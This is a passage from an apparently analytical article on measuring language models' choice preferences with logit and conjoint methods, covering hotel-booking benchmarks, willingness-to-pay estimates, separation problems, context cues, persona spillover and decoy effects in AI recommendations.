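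Baig and Ali work for Fandaqah, a travel and hospitality company in Saudi Arabia, which paid for the computing. Baig and Gillani are affiliated with Hamdard University in Karachi. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and design before collecting the main data, which limits how far anyone could have steered the results, but they share the code and data only on request.

### Does the audit show that factors interact?

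Baig and colleagues tested two interactions between features. A high rating helped a hotel more when it was based on many reviews, and this result was highly significant. The researchers think the models use the number of reviews to judge how far to trust the rating. They had also expected a large number of reviews to count for less when the latest one was 11 months old, but found no significant difference.

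The reference-level problem doesn't affect these results, because the researchers tested all the terms of each interaction together. But the choice of scale does affect them, because the tests used the probability scale, where a purely additive score also produces interactions. We can estimate how large these interactions would be from the average effects. Exactly one hotel in five gets the recommendation and the levels were equally common, so the average effects imply a choice rate for each level.

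| Level | Choice rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Rating 3.9 | 6.1% | −2.74 |
| Rating 4.3 | 16.2% | −1.65 |
| Rating 4.7 | 37.7% | −0.50 |
| $129 | 37.1% | −0.53 |
| $189 | 15.8% | −1.68 |
| $249 | 7.1% | −2.57 |

In percentage points, the second step in rating seems to matter twice as much as the first, and the first price increase more than twice as much as the second. On the log-odds scale, the two rating steps are almost equal, at about 1.1 each, and the two price steps are 1.15 and 0.90. Much of the apparent difference between steps therefore comes from measuring effects on the probability scale.

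The same calculation for the number of reviews puts hotels with 2,100 reviews about 0.5 above hotels with 45. If rating and number of reviews add up in log-odds, the top rating should be worth about 27 points for a hotel with 45 reviews and about 37 points for one with 2,100. An additive score predicts an interaction of about 9 points in the direction Baig and colleagues found. For the number of reviews and their recency, it predicts only about half a point, which would be very hard to detect. We would expect both results if the models' scores were additive.

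This estimate is rough because it treats averaged choice rates as if they came from a single typical choice. Eight of the eleven retested models also gave the same answer all five times, so their choice probabilities reflect changes in the rival hotels more than randomness in their answers. The argument still holds for these models, because a hotel with few reviews beats only weak rivals and a better rating often isn't enough to put it first, whereas a hotel with many reviews is already closer to winning. The interaction would count against an additive score only if it were clearly larger than 9 points or remained when measured in log-odds.

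### Travellers and stated reasons

The effects also depended on who was asking. Baig and colleagues tested for three such differences and found all three. The table gives the effects in dollars a night, which the researchers calculated by dividing each effect by the effect of adding one dollar to the price.

| Feature | Business traveller | Family | Eco-minded couple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating 4.7 instead of 3.9 | $152.8 | $98.2 | $135.2 |
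| Eco-certificate | $39.3 | $36.8 | $65.4 |
| Chain instead of independent | $0.7 | −$5.3 | −$16.5 |
| First place on the list | $18.8 | $7.2 | $9.5 |

The family's figures are lower mainly because price affected the recommendations for the family the most. Unlike the interaction between rating and reviews, these shifts can't come from the probability scale alone, because changing the scale would not make eco-certificates more valuable and ratings less valuable relative to price. No single set of weights describes the models' choices for all three travellers. But the family's request mentioned its budget and the couple's mentioned sustainability, so these two shifts mostly show that the models act on what users tell them. The penalty for chains is more interesting because the couple hadn't mentioned them. The models may associate independent hotels with sustainability.

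Each model also explained its choice in one or two sentences. The researchers ranked the features by how often these explanations mentioned them and compared this ranking with the ranking by effect size. The rank correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.85, with a median of about 0.69, so the features mentioned most often tended to have the largest effects on the models' choices. With eight features, including list position, a single correlation must reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level. The evidence for a typical model is therefore weak on its own, though all twelve correlations were positive.

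At most 0.7% of the models' reasons mentioned list position, and few mentioned the number of reviews, although both affected the choices. One model mentioned the hotel's brand in 55% of its reasons, but ownership accounted for only 2.0% of the summed sizes of all the effects. The researchers regard this as over-reporting.

That conclusion is less secure than the one about position. The 2.0% describes all the models together, and brands may affect the choices of the model in question more than those of the others. An average near zero can also hide real effects in opposite directions, as with the hotel bar. If belonging to a chain helps in some choices and hurts in others, a model could accurately give it as a reason in many of them even though the AMCE for chain membership is close to zero. A reason may also mention a chain only to describe the hotel. To find out whether a stated reason was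 true of a particular choice, researchers would have to change that feature in that choice and ask the model again, as Freedman and Toni did when they deleted factors.

### Moral judgment in nine numbers

Studies of moral judgment rely even more heavily on averages. The nine AMCEs from the Moral Machine's self-driving car dilemmas cover the potential victims' age, sex, fitness, social status, species and number, whether they are crossing legally, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car must swerve to spare them.

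*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* measures each model's distance from the human averages as the square root of the sum of the nine squared differences. The study covers 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, using published estimates for models whose companies don't disclose their size. Distance was proportional to size to the power of −0.10, so a model ten times as large was about 21% closer to the human averages. Size explained half of the variation in distance on a logarithmic scale. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer, especially the smaller ones.

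The largest model is nearly 4,000 times the size of the smallest, but its fitted distance from people's answers is only 56% lower. The wording of the prompt can matter about as much as a large difference in size. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, gave three models, all now old, one of 14 personas, such as "a very religious person", and compared their answers with those of the matching group of people. GPT-4o's distance was 0.85 without a persona, 0.71 as an older person and 1.16 as a progressive. The rise from 0.85 to 1.16 is as large as the difference the scaling study would predict between two models if one were about 20 times the size of the other.

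Political personas changed GPT-4o's answers the most. With a conservative persona, it tended to spare people of higher social status, and with a progressive persona, it tended to spare people of lower status. An average over these personas could put GPT-4o close to neutral on social status, which would misdescribe both sets of answers. Among the human participants, all nine preferences had the same direction in every group that Kim and colleagues examined.

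Reducing nine numbers to one distance loses information too. A model that differs from people by 0.1 on every factor has the same distance, 0.3, as a model that matches them on eight factors and differs by 0.3 on sex. Most people would find the second model's judgments more troubling.

The distance also doesn't separate different values from inconsistent answers. If a model had the same averages as humans but answered a fifth of the dilemmas at random, all nine of its AMCEs would shrink by a fifth, and it would appear to give every factor less weight than people do. Some of the improvement with size may therefore come from more consistent answers. The scaling study found that larger models' distances were more alike, and it raises the possibility that size mainly makes models more consistent.

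The nine averages also don't show how the considerations combine. Suppose one model always spares the larger group, while another does so only if that group is crossing legally and otherwise decides by age. The averages would show that group size affects the second model's choices less, and that age and legality affect them more. They wouldn't show that the second model ignores group size when the larger group is crossing illegally, which is what a regulator would most want to know about its rule. To detect such a rule, researchers would have to report the effect of group size separately for legal and illegal crossings, using enough dilemmas in which both vary.

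Abramson and colleagues' objection can be raised against the human averages used as the target, because they combine the answers of millions of people who disagree. A model that matched all nine averages exactly might still judge individual dilemmas in a way no actual person would, and it might side with the minority in many of them. Researchers could test this directly by comparing the model's answer to each dilemma with the share of people who gave the same answer.

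## Comparing weights across models

Random answers shrink both a model's average effects and the weights in a logistic formula. If one model's price weight is half another's, the first may be less sensitive to price, or it may choose less consistently. An analyst has to separate these explanations to compare models.

### The same trade-off with more or less noise

Suppose two language models choose between hotels. In the first model's formula, each rating point has a weight of 2 and each extra $40 in price has a weight of −1. In the second model's formula, the weights are 4 and −2. Hotel A is rated one point higher than hotel B but costs more.

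| A's extra cost | First model picks A | Second model picks A |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | 73% | 88% |
| $80 | 50% | 50% |
| $120 | 27% | 12% |

Both models treat a rating point as worth $80, but the second applies this trade-off more consistently. Bierlaire explains in *Choice with multiple alternatives* that the logit formula multiplies every weight by a common scale and that choices reveal only the products. A scale near zero makes all options almost equally likely, and a very large scale makes the highest-scoring option almost certain to be chosen. Analysts usually set the scale to 1, so the weights they report include it. According to *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, some researchers think much of the apparent variety in consumers' tastes is variation in scale, meaning that some people choose more randomly than others.

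In a language model, the temperature is part of this scale. Buchanan and Foster showed that it divides the log-odds, so lowering it from 1 to 0.5 turns weights of 2 and −1 into 4 and −2. Consistent with this, *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) reports that in simulated market shares for Pampers nappies, choices sampled at temperatures below 1 exaggerated the leading option's share.

Giving two models the same temperature doesn't put them on the same scale, because their raw scores may differ in size. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) adds that temperature doesn't work the same way at every provider. In that study, GPT-4o picked the gamble with the highest expected utility less often as the temperature rose. The experiment on a Claude model was too small to detect even an effect as large as GPT-4o's.

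Factors missing from the formula also shrink the weights. Mood points out in *Logistic Regression* that this happens even if the missing factors are unrelated to the recorded ones. Suppose each rating point adds 1.2 to the log-odds that a model picks a hotel, and a sea view, which the analyst doesn't record, adds 2. In pairs that differ by one rating point, the model picks the better-rated hotel 96% of the time if only that hotel has the view and 31% of the time if only the other one does. If the two cases are equally common, the average is 64%, which corresponds to a rating weight of only 0.56. This can also happen at a temperature of zero, because unrecorded features still vary from prompt to prompt.

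### Willingness to pay

Dividing a feature's weight by the price weight, as in the first hotel example, cancels the common scale. The result, called willingness to pay, is $80 per rating point for both models above, because 2/1 and 4/2 both equal 2 and each price step is $40. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, explains that analysts can also write the formula to estimate these money values directly. With fixed weights, this gives the same values and fit as dividing afterwards.

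The ratio of the rating weight to the price weight shows whether a model with a smaller price weight is less sensitive to price or just noisier. Suppose one model has weights of 2 on rating and −1 on price, and a second model's price weight is −0.5. If the second model's rating weight is 1, it makes the same trade-off with more noise, and a rating point is still worth $80. If its rating weight is 2, it is less sensitive to price, and the point is worth $160. Hess draws this distinction for people with different incomes. If income multiplies the whole score, it can't affect willingness to pay, but if it changes only the response to price, it changes how much people will pay for every other feature. Forecasting bookings also requires the scale of the weights, which determines how often a model departs from its usual trade-off.

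When the score depends on the logarithm of price, a dollar matters less at higher prices, so willingness to pay has to refer to a particular price. If w is the rating weight and b is the size of the weight on log price, then

willingness to pay for one point = (w / b) × price

A model that would pay $100 for a point at a nightly rate of $250 would therefore pay $200 at $500.

The ratio becomes unreliable when the price weight is close to zero. If that weight could plausibly be anywhere between −0.01 and −0.1 per step, a feature with a weight of 1 is worth anything from 10 to 100 price steps. In the Hong Kong study by Reusens and colleagues, no room cost more than HK$3,200 a night. Yet when the prompt described a business traveller whose company paid for everything, Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices implied that access to the hotel club was worth HK$92,562. Price probably had little effect on these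 choices. If the estimated price weight is positive, all the money values change sign and become meaningless.

### When a model always gives the same answer

Suppose an analyst shows a model only two kinds of hotel pairs, and hotel A is rated one point higher than hotel B in both. The model always picks A when A costs $40 more, and always picks B when A costs $120 more. Weights of 2 per rating point and −1 per $40 give each of these answers a probability of 73%. Weights of 4 and −2 give them 88%, and weights of 20 and −10 give them 99.995%. Increasing both weights in proportion always improves the fit, so no finite set of weights is best.

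The choices don't determine the trade-off either. Weights of 3 and −2 make a rating point worth $60, while weights of 5 and −2 make it worth $100, and both pairs predict every choice. Any value strictly between $40 and $120 also predicts every choice, and with large enough weights the fit is as close to perfect as we like.

Statisticians call this problem separation. Albert and Anderson proved in 1984 that a logistic regression has an infinite estimate if and only if separation occurs, according to *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (2018). Software usually stops at some large number instead. In *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall*, Rusch, Sablica and Hornik (2026) give an example from a survey about trips to a Texas lake, in which everyone who had paid the annual user fee had visited. The regression gave the fee a weight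 of 15.98, with a standard error of 603 and a p-value of 0.98. An analyst who looked only at the p-value would conclude that the fee had no effect, even though paying it perfectly predicted a visit.

A common remedy is Firth's correction, a small penalty that keeps the weights finite. But when a model's choices are perfectly consistent, the corrected weight depends on the number of questions. If a model picks the cheaper of two otherwise equal hotels 10 times out of 10, the corrected weight for that price difference is 3.0. If it does so 100 times out of 100, the weight is 5.3. These weights shouldn't be used to compare models that answered different numbers of questions.

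Rusch and colleagues list other remedies, such as ridge penalties and priors that give extreme weights low probability. They advise against dropping the factor that causes the separation, since it may be the most predictive one. Collecting more data helps if the separation is an accident of a small sample.

Researchers who study language models can also add pairs near the switching point, such as price differences of $60, $80 and $100 in the example, to narrow the range of possible trade-offs. They can sample answers at a temperature above zero or, with open models, read the log-odds directly, which are finite even if the model never changes its answer. Sometimes a rule describes the choices better than weights do. When Reusens and colleagues told Gemini 3.1 Pro that the user was a student travelling on a tight budget, the model always chose the cheapest room, so they reported that rule and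 fitted no weights.

### PriceBench

Kireyev's PriceBench, published in September 2026, is the largest of these comparisons of booking preferences, with 28 models from eight providers. It uses 179 real New York hotels with prices from $45 to $1,650 a night. Half of its 3,600 tasks offer two hotels and half offer three. Each model answered every task twice, with the order changed the second time. The prompt was a request for a one-night booking and didn't include the traveller's tastes or budget.

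In one task, models chose between a three-star hotel near Times Square with a review score of 8.0 for $148 and a four-star hotel with a score of 8.2 for $281. GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma3 27B were among the models that chose the cheaper hotel, while Phi-4 Mini and DeepSeek-R1 7B chose the more expensive one.

For the main analysis, Kireyev fitted a separate logit formula to each model's choices between two hotels, with factors including price, stars, review score, breakfast and free cancellation. Kireyev left out any model that chose the first-listed hotel more than 85% or less than 15% of the time. This excluded the five models mentioned earlier, all small and open: Llama 3.2 1B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 0.6B and two 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama. Llama 3.2 1B chose the first hotel every time, so the constant for its position effect has no finite estimate, and its answers contain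 no information about its response to price.

Raising the temperature to 0.7 didn't reveal hidden preferences. Four of the five models still chose the first hotel at least 89% of the time. Qwen3 0.6B chose it only 52% of the time, but the hotels' features explained almost none of its choices.

### The shape of the price response

Two of the other 23 models hardly responded to price. For the remaining 21, the weight on log price ranged from −0.40 for Qwen3 30B-A3B to −7.02 for GPT-5.4. If two hotels are equally attractive and one raises its price by 10%, GPT-5.4's chance of picking that hotel falls from 50% to about 34%, and Qwen3 30B-A3B's falls to about 49%.

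Kireyev compared a straight line with a logarithm for describing the effect of price on each of these 21 models. The straight line fitted better for ten models, the logarithm fitted better for another ten, and the two tied for one. The difference matters to a seller because a $20 discount has the same effect on a $100 room as on an $800 room if the effect follows a straight line, but about nine times as much effect on the $100 room if it follows a logarithm. The models that responded most strongly to price, including GPT-5.4, tended to follow the straight line.

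Kireyev also estimated a separate score for each tenth of the price distribution, without assuming any shape for the effect of price. The scores for Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma3 4B hardly changed with price up to about $200, then dropped. GPT-5.4 Nano gave the second-cheapest tenth a higher score than the cheapest, by 0.62 in log-odds, possibly because a very low price suggests poor quality. For the most price-sensitive models, scores fell less across the cheaper rooms than either simple curve predicts, then fell steeply among the most expensive. The straight line is therefore the better of the two approximations for these models, but it is not exact. All these shapes are compatible with an additive model.

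### What a review point is worth

Models with larger price weights tended to have larger review weights too (the correlation across the 23 models was 0.55), as we would expect if models differ in scale. Kireyev therefore compared how much models were willing to pay for one extra point on the ten-point review scale, using the logarithmic formula and a nightly rate of $250. The amount ranged about sixteenfold, from $68 to $1,071, across the 20 models with reliable weights for both factors. The table shows five of these models. The review weights can be calculated from the other two numbers, and the last column shows the result of using the same formula for a full one-point difference.

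| Model | Weight on log price | Review weight | Willingness to pay for a point | Price at which a hotel rated one point lower matches a $250 hotel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 9B | −5.71 | 1.6 | $68 | $190 |
| GPT-5.4 | −7.02 | 3.0 | $107 | $163 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | −4.56 | 4.0 | $222 | $103 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −2.47 | 4.9 | $500 | $34 |
| Phi-4 Mini | −0.76 | 3.3 | $1,071 | $3 |

GPT-5.4 and Phi-4 Mini have almost the same review weight, so the tenfold gap in their willingness to pay comes almost entirely from their different price weights. A difference in scale can't explain the gap, because it would have changed the review and price weights by the same factor.

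The figure of $1,071 is a rate for small differences, so we shouldn't read it as the price difference that would offset a full point. Taken literally, Phi-4 Mini's weights imply that offsetting a full point would take a price difference of more than seventyfold, but the most expensive room in the benchmark costs only about 37 times as much as the cheapest.

Within the GPT-5.4 family, willingness to pay rose as the models got smaller, from $107 to $500, and the 95% intervals for the three models don't overlap. Across all the models, though, willingness to pay had no clear relationship with scores on a public capability index. Models with higher scores did choose hotels more consistently.

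Kireyev also collected estimates of what people pay for a review point. Those based on posted hotel prices range from roughly $2 to $22 at a rate of $250, and those based on real bookings range from $0 to $61. The median language model's figure was $269. These figures are hard to compare because the studies measured different things in different ways, and nobody has given the PriceBench tasks to people. Kireyev suggests that language models may value quality more because they aren't spending their own money.

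### Which results survive a change of format

Kireyev retested six models with four other prompts. He presented the hotels as structured data (JSON) in one, listed the price first in another, asked the model to book for a value-conscious client in the third, and let it reason before answering in the fourth. The table shows willingness to pay, in dollars, for a review point.

| Model | Original | JSON | Price first | Client | Reasoning |
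|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 9B | 70 | 43 | 98 | 215 | 37 |
| Qwen3 4B | 128 | 203 | 134 | 150 | 56 |
| Gemma3 27B | 209 | 228 | 241 | 632 | – |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 212 | 253 | 173 | 427 | 176 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 462 | 619 | 465 | 748 | 281 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 1,020 | – | 1,406 | 1,063 | 147 |

The models ranked in nearly the same order in the first three variants as in the original, with rank correlations of at least 0.89. Reasoning changed the order more, with a rank correlation of 0.70. Phi-4 Mini fell from $1,020 to $147, and from first to third among the five models tested. With only five models, a correlation that high would occur by chance about 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the order stays similar with reasoning.

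Phi-4 Mini's fall wasn't just a change in consistency, because its price weight more than doubled, from −0.80 to −1.73, while its review weight fell from 3.25 to 1.02. With JSON, its price weight was 0.03 (standard error 0.14), so no meaningful ratio exists. Mentioning a value-conscious client raised the value of a review point for all six models, although we might have expected this to make them more careful about price.

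The shape assumed for the price response also affects the dollar values. When the response was assumed to be a straight line for every model, the dollar values varied about 31-fold across the 20 models instead of 16-fold, but the models' order hardly changed. The ranking is therefore more reliable than any particular dollar figure.

In another test, Kireyev used weights fitted to choices between pairs to predict five models' choices among five hotels. The models chose the hotel with the highest predicted score 42% to 52% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so the weights carry over to longer lists. But Llama 3.1 8B, one of the five models excluded earlier, took the first hotel in 61% of these tasks, and Mistral-Nemo 12B did so in 56%. For these two, always predicting the first hotel would have been more accurate than using the weights, which correctly predicted 42% and 47% of their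 choices.

### Hotel rooms in Hong Kong

Reusens and colleagues (February 2026) compared three models with human guests, using room features and valuations from a 2015 study by Masiero, Heo and Pan. The prompt said that the user relied on the assistant to make all their decisions. The researchers also tried four smaller models but left them out because of problems such as poor fit, a tendency to choose the first option and positive price weights.

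The table gives willingness to pay in Hong Kong dollars (about 7.8 to the US dollar) when the prompt contained no information about the user.

| Feature | People | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view instead of city view | 771 | 511 | 116 | 264 |
| One floor higher | 22 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Access to the hotel club | 437 | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 |
| Wine and beer in the free minibar | 226 | 325 | 304 | 165 |
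| Guest smartphone | 164 | 1,287 | 377 | 128 |
| Refundable booking | 122 | 1,616 | 712 | 439 |

All three models valued club access and refundable bookings far more than people did, and a harbour view less. Comparing raw weights between the models would have been misleading. With all features on a common scale, Gemini's weights were 9.94 for club access and −13.25 for price, while Llama's were 1.94 and −1.17. Gemini had the larger weight for club access but would have paid less than half as much for it as Llama.

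Gemini's choices were also close to separation, which makes the size of its weights unstable. When the researchers swapped the two rooms in every pair, its weight for club access fell 31%, from 9.94 to 6.83, while its willingness to pay fell only 15%, from HK$849 to HK$725. Willingness to pay was much less stable for some of the other models. For the harbour view, it fell from HK$511 to HK$193 for Llama and rose from HK$116 to HK$365 for GPT-4o. Each set of weights came from only 240 choices, so small differences in the table mean little.

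The models valued club access highly partly because the prompt described it as including breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When the researchers said only whether the user had access to the club, its value fell by about half for all three models. They regard this as a framing effect that hotels could exploit. But the shorter text leaves out real benefits, and a person who didn't know that breakfast was included would probably pay less too.

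## How context changes the weights

In the Hong Kong study by Reusens and colleagues, access to the hotel club lost about half its value when the prompt described it more briefly, so no single weight for club access fits both prompts. Context here means everything that can affect a choice other than the levels of the factors in the two options being compared. It includes the wording of the prompt, what the user is shopping for and the other options on the list.

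### Shifts, reweighting and set dependence

Context can affect a weighted sum in three ways:

- A shift adds a constant to one option's score. The phrase "best seller" might add 0.5 to a product, whatever its price and rating.
- Reweighting changes how much a factor counts. A user who mentions a tight budget might double the weight on price.
- Set dependence makes an option's value depend on which other options are present. A job candidate might look better because a slightly weaker one has also applied.

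Extra terms can handle shifts and reweighting. Let z be 1 when a cue, such as a remark about the budget, is in the prompt and 0 when it isn't. Then

log-odds of A = b0 + c z + Σ (w_f + h_f z) d_f

The number c is the shift towards A, and h_f is the change in the weight of factor f. If every h_f is zero, the old weights stay correct and the analyst only needs to add c. Otherwise the analyst has to fit new weights for the new context. The formula cannot represent set dependence, because the differences d_f compare only A and B, so adding an option C changes none of the terms.

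A shift and a reweighting can look identical. Suppose a model chooses between a standard jam and a fancy one that is one step better in quality and costs one step more. With weights of 1 for quality and 1.5 for price, the fancy jam scores −0.5 relative to the standard one. If the user then mentions that the jam is a present, this might add 1 to the fancy jam's score (a shift) or change the weights to 1.5 for quality and 1 for price (a reweighting). Either way, the score becomes +0.5. The table shows how often the model picks the fancy jam.

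| Price gap | No cue | Cue adds 1 | Cue changes the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 37.8% | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| Two steps | 11.9% | 26.9% | 37.8% |

An analyst who tests only the smaller price gap can't tell the two apart.

### Selling phrases as shifts

Buecheler and colleagues treat a selling phrase as adding a constant to a product's score, so the price increase that cancels the phrase is that constant divided by the price weight. They also tested whether the effects of phrases add up in GPT-4o, using all eight combinations of claims about popularity, expert approval and scarce stock. Neutral sentences filled the empty slots to keep the length the same. They detected no interaction on the log-odds scale, but with six pairs of products they could have missed a moderate one.

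However, the constant depends on the product. "Recommended by audio experts" offset a price increase of 19.8% on headphones but only 1.9% on a coffee machine, where a claim about relevant experts offset 21.6%. The constant also seems to depend on position. Moving a product from second place to first raised the price increase it could bear by 12.6 percentage points with the expert claim, but by only 2.4 with the strongest popularity claim. These rises would be equal if the phrase and the first position each added a constant and price had a straight-line effect. Some of the difference may be due to chance, given so few products.

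### Treats and practical purchases

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested directly whether context changes the weights. They took their predictions from a theory of human choice that Shleifer had developed with other economists. In this theory, people first sort a purchase into a familiar category, which then determines the factors they attend to. For example, jam is a treat in an organic farm shop but a staple in a convenience store, so shoppers would give quality more weight relative to price in the farm shop.

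The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent five versions of each of 100 products, rising in price and quality, and had GPT-5.4 score the quality of each description from 0 to 100. Pairing neighbouring versions in both orders gave 800 choices between a standard and a premium product. They presented each choice once with a plain statement of what the user needed and once with each of ten cues.

| Subject of the cue | Treat | Practical purchase |
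|---|---|---|
| Reason for shopping | Curious, considering an upgrade | Replacing a worn-out product without overpaying |
| Shop | Specialist page with staff picks | Marketplace page sorted by price |
| Payment | Gift card | Ordinary bank account |
| Justification | Small reward after a demanding project | Ordinary purchase, no special reason |
| Focus | How the product would improve the experience | How to complete the purchase |

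This made 8,800 prompts. To measure sensitivity to price, the researchers multiplied the premium product's price by ten factors between 1 and 2, for another 88,000 prompts. To measure sensitivity to quality, they rewrote the product's description at five slightly different levels of quality, for another 44,000. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Every model chose the premium product more often with the treat cues than with the practical ones, on average more than twice as often. The justification cues had the largest effect, an increase of 248%, and the payment cues the smallest, at 36%. Without a cue, the models' choices were much closer to those they made with the treat cues, so most of the gap came from the practical cues making them choose premium products less often.

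Some of these cues come close to an instruction. A user who wants a replacement "without overpaying" has asked for a cheaper product, and a model that recommends one is following the request. The payment cues contain no such hint, which may be why they had the smallest effect.

To separate shifts from reweighting, Sun and colleagues fitted this regression to each model's log-odds of choosing the premium product:

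log-odds = β_H H + β_R log r + β_HR H log r + controls

H is 1 for a treat cue and 0 for a practical one. In the price trials, r is the multiplier on the premium price, and in the quality trials it is the ratio of the two quality scores. The controls are the product pair, the type of cue and the order of the options. β_H is a shift, like c in the earlier formula, and β_HR is a reweighting, like h_f. The researchers predicted a positive β_HR in both sets of trials, which would mean that a treat cue makes a model less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality.

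GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash don't reveal their log-odds, which left ten models and five types of cue, or 50 combinations.

| Effect of the treat cue | Share of combinations |
|---|---|
| Less sensitive to price, more sensitive to quality (as predicted) | 26% |
| More sensitive to price, less sensitive to quality | 12% |
| More sensitive to both, or less sensitive to both | 62% |

If each sensitivity rose or fell at random, the shares would be 25%, 25% and 50%, so the predicted pattern appeared about as often as expected by chance. Shop cues produced it in six of the ten models, the most of any of the five types of cue. Cues about the reason for shopping produced it in none, so no model showed it for all five types.

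The 62% are weaker evidence against the theory than they seem. When both sensitivities rise or fall together, the cue may have scaled the weights without changing the trade-off. If both rise but sensitivity to quality rises proportionally more, the model will pay more for quality, as the theory predicts. Comparing the ratio of the two sensitivities under each cue would be a fairer test.

The cues therefore changed choices much more reliably than they changed the balance between price and quality. In the regression, this looks mostly like a shift towards premium products, but its size varies, so an analyst would need different constants for different products. In seven of the open models, the cues had the largest effect on products that are neither clearly treats nor clearly practical, and a smaller one on products such as dish soap or watercolour paints. Their effect was also larger when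 the model was nearly undecided without a cue. That held on the log-odds scale, so the shape of the logistic curve can't explain it.

Earlier parts of the prompt matter too. The researchers put eight shopping problems about other products, without answers, before a question that had no cue. The share of premium choices was 49% when all eight problems had practical cues and 74% when all eight had treat cues.

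### Larger models and longer reasoning

Sun and colleagues found that neither larger models nor longer reasoning consistently reduced these effects. Both should reduce them if the effects come from limited computing capacity. The two largest Qwen 3 models were less sensitive to the cues than the two smaller ones, but Gemma 3 27B was about three times as sensitive as Gemma 3 4B. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were more sensitive on average than Qwen 3 32B. More capable models may be more sensitive because they are better at guessing what a user wants from a passing remark.

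Letting the four Qwen models reason before answering didn't reduce the cues' effect on choices, and it increased the effect in the 8B and 14B models. Reasoning produced the predicted changes in both sensitivities in all four models, but only for the focus cues, which almost explicitly state what to attend to. Results for the other cues were inconsistent.

The researchers didn't ask people the same questions, so the comparison with humans rests on the theory and on earlier experiments with somewhat different cues.

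### When one preference changes another

In the hotel audit, the models steered an eco-minded couple away from chains, although the couple hadn't mentioned them. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (September 2026), Ren, Zhang and colleagues tested for this kind of spillover between preferences that have no obvious connection. Their prompts described a user who either liked or avoided risk, then asked whether the user would take a bright tangerine phone case or a muted pewter one with the same price and fit. Other questions paired preferences about time with choices about sound.

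The researchers counted a spillover when changing the stated preference moved the probability of the unrelated choice by more than 15 percentage points. Spillover is easy to excuse when the prompt doesn't mention colour, because the model has to guess and may associate adventurous people with bright colours. So the researchers also tried prompts that said the user had a definite colour preference and prompts that said the user had none.

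When the user stated a definite preference, at most 3.6% of 477 test scenarios showed spillover in any of five open models. When the user stated no preference, the share ranged from 37.7% to 76.3% across the models. On 160 newly written questions, with one of the five models replaced, the share ranged from 51% to 81%. A user with no preference needn't pick each colour half the time, but how often they pick each one shouldn't depend on their attitude to risk.

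In the earlier formula, the persona is z and colour is a factor whose h_f should be zero but isn't. A researcher who changes the persona to alter only the weight on risk therefore changes the weight on colour as well. In an experiment by Ren and colleagues, models chose between a volatile fund and a stable one for a user with no colour preference, and the prompt said that the colours of the funds' brochures were random. Changing the user from risk-averse to risk-seeking raised the volatile fund's chance of selection by 95.0 points when that fund had the vivid brochure, and by 69.5 points when the brochures were swapped.

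The 25.5-point gap is an average over five models. Three had large gaps, and the other two had gaps near zero or slightly negative. Using each colour pairing equally often cancels the gap, but it doesn't recover the effect without colours. In four of the five models, the balanced estimate was less than 90% of that effect.

When the researchers stopped the model from using the description of the user while it compared the options, the spillover fell by 72% to 88%, but the intended effect on risky choices also nearly disappeared. Blocking only some of the connections weakened both effects, so the researchers found no setting that kept one and removed the other in all five models.

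### The attraction effect

Separate weights for each user or prompt don't help when an option's value depends on the other options available. The best-known example is the attraction effect, which Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto documented in consumers in 1982. Suppose a hospital is hiring a nurse and considers two kinds of experience equally important.

| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
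|---|---|---|
| A | 3 years | 6 years |
| B | 6 years | 3 years |
| C | 2 years | 5 years |

If each year counts for 1, A and B both score 9 and C scores 7. The logit formula gives each option a probability proportional to e raised to its score, so a chooser who follows it picks A half the time and B half the time when only those two apply. When C applies too, it gets 6.3%, and A and B each fall from 50% to 46.8%.

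The attraction effect occurs when adding C raises A's share instead, say to 60%. C is worse than A on both factors but beats B on patient care, so it makes A look strong without doing the same for B. Fixed scores can't produce this effect, even with a different kind of noise. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) notes that models giving each option a fixed score plus random noise satisfy "regularity", meaning that adding an option can never raise another option's probability.

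A chooser can show the attraction effect without changing any weights. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) derives the effect from a rule that adds up ranks instead of levels. Suppose two factors have equal weight, and a candidate gets one point on each factor for every rival they beat. A and B each win on one factor, so they tie with one point each. If C also applies, and beats B on one factor but A on neither, A has three points, B two and C one, so A wins. The weights are still equal, but the points depend on who else has applied.

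Other theories let the weights depend on which options are listed. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, use salience theory, in which people give too much weight to whichever factor stands out among the options. They cite the retailer Williams-Sonoma, which sold more of its existing bread maker after introducing a larger and more expensive one. Theories of this type differ on the effect of a wider range of prices. In one, it makes people attend to price more, and in another, it makes any given price difference seem smaller.

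### Decoys for language models

In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo on candidates like these for six occupations, averaging the results over every order of presentation. Adding the weaker candidate, or decoy, raised the target's chances in all six occupations for GPT-3.5 and in five for GPT-4 Turbo. The exception was mechanical engineers, but the effect appeared there too when the decoy had the same degree as the target. Adding a warning about decoys to the prompt didn't remove the bias.

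GPT-4 Turbo also showed signs of a compromise effect, in which an option gains appeal by becoming the middle one. This happened, for example, when the third candidate had 1 year of one kind of experience and 8 of the other. The ranking rule can't explain this result, because it gives A, B and the new candidate two points each.

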